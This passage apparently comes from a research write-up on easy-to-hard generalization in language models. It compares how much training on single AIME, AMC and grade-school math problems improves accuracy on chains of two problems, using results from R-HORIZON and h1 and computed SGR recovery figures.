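
*R-HORIZON* also comes close to the reverse experiment, training on single problems that people find hard and testing on chains. In a long training run on single problems, accuracy rose by 36.6 points on AIME 2024 but by only 9.1 on pairs of AIME 2024 problems. Having to solve both problems explains only part of the difference. If errors were independent and the pairs random, a 36.6-point rise on single problems would produce a rise of at least 13.4 points on pairs (0.366², the case of a model that started at zero).

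The shorter runs in the table allow an SGR calculation, with single problems as the easy training data and chains of two as the hard data. For AIME 2024 pairs it is

(16.7 − 16.4) / (34.1 − 16.4) = 2%.

The figure is 25% for AIME 2025 pairs and 19% for AMC pairs. In *h1*, the first stage of training on single grade-school problems recovered 21% of the gain on pairs. All three are far below the 97% that Hase and colleagues found between high-school and college questions. Training on single problems therefore helps little with chains, whether the problems come from grade school or from competitions.

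Neither study varied how hard people found the single problems while keeping everything else the same. That would take two training runs from the same starting model, one on problems with low difficulty ratings and one on problems with high ratings, with both resulting models tested on the same chains.
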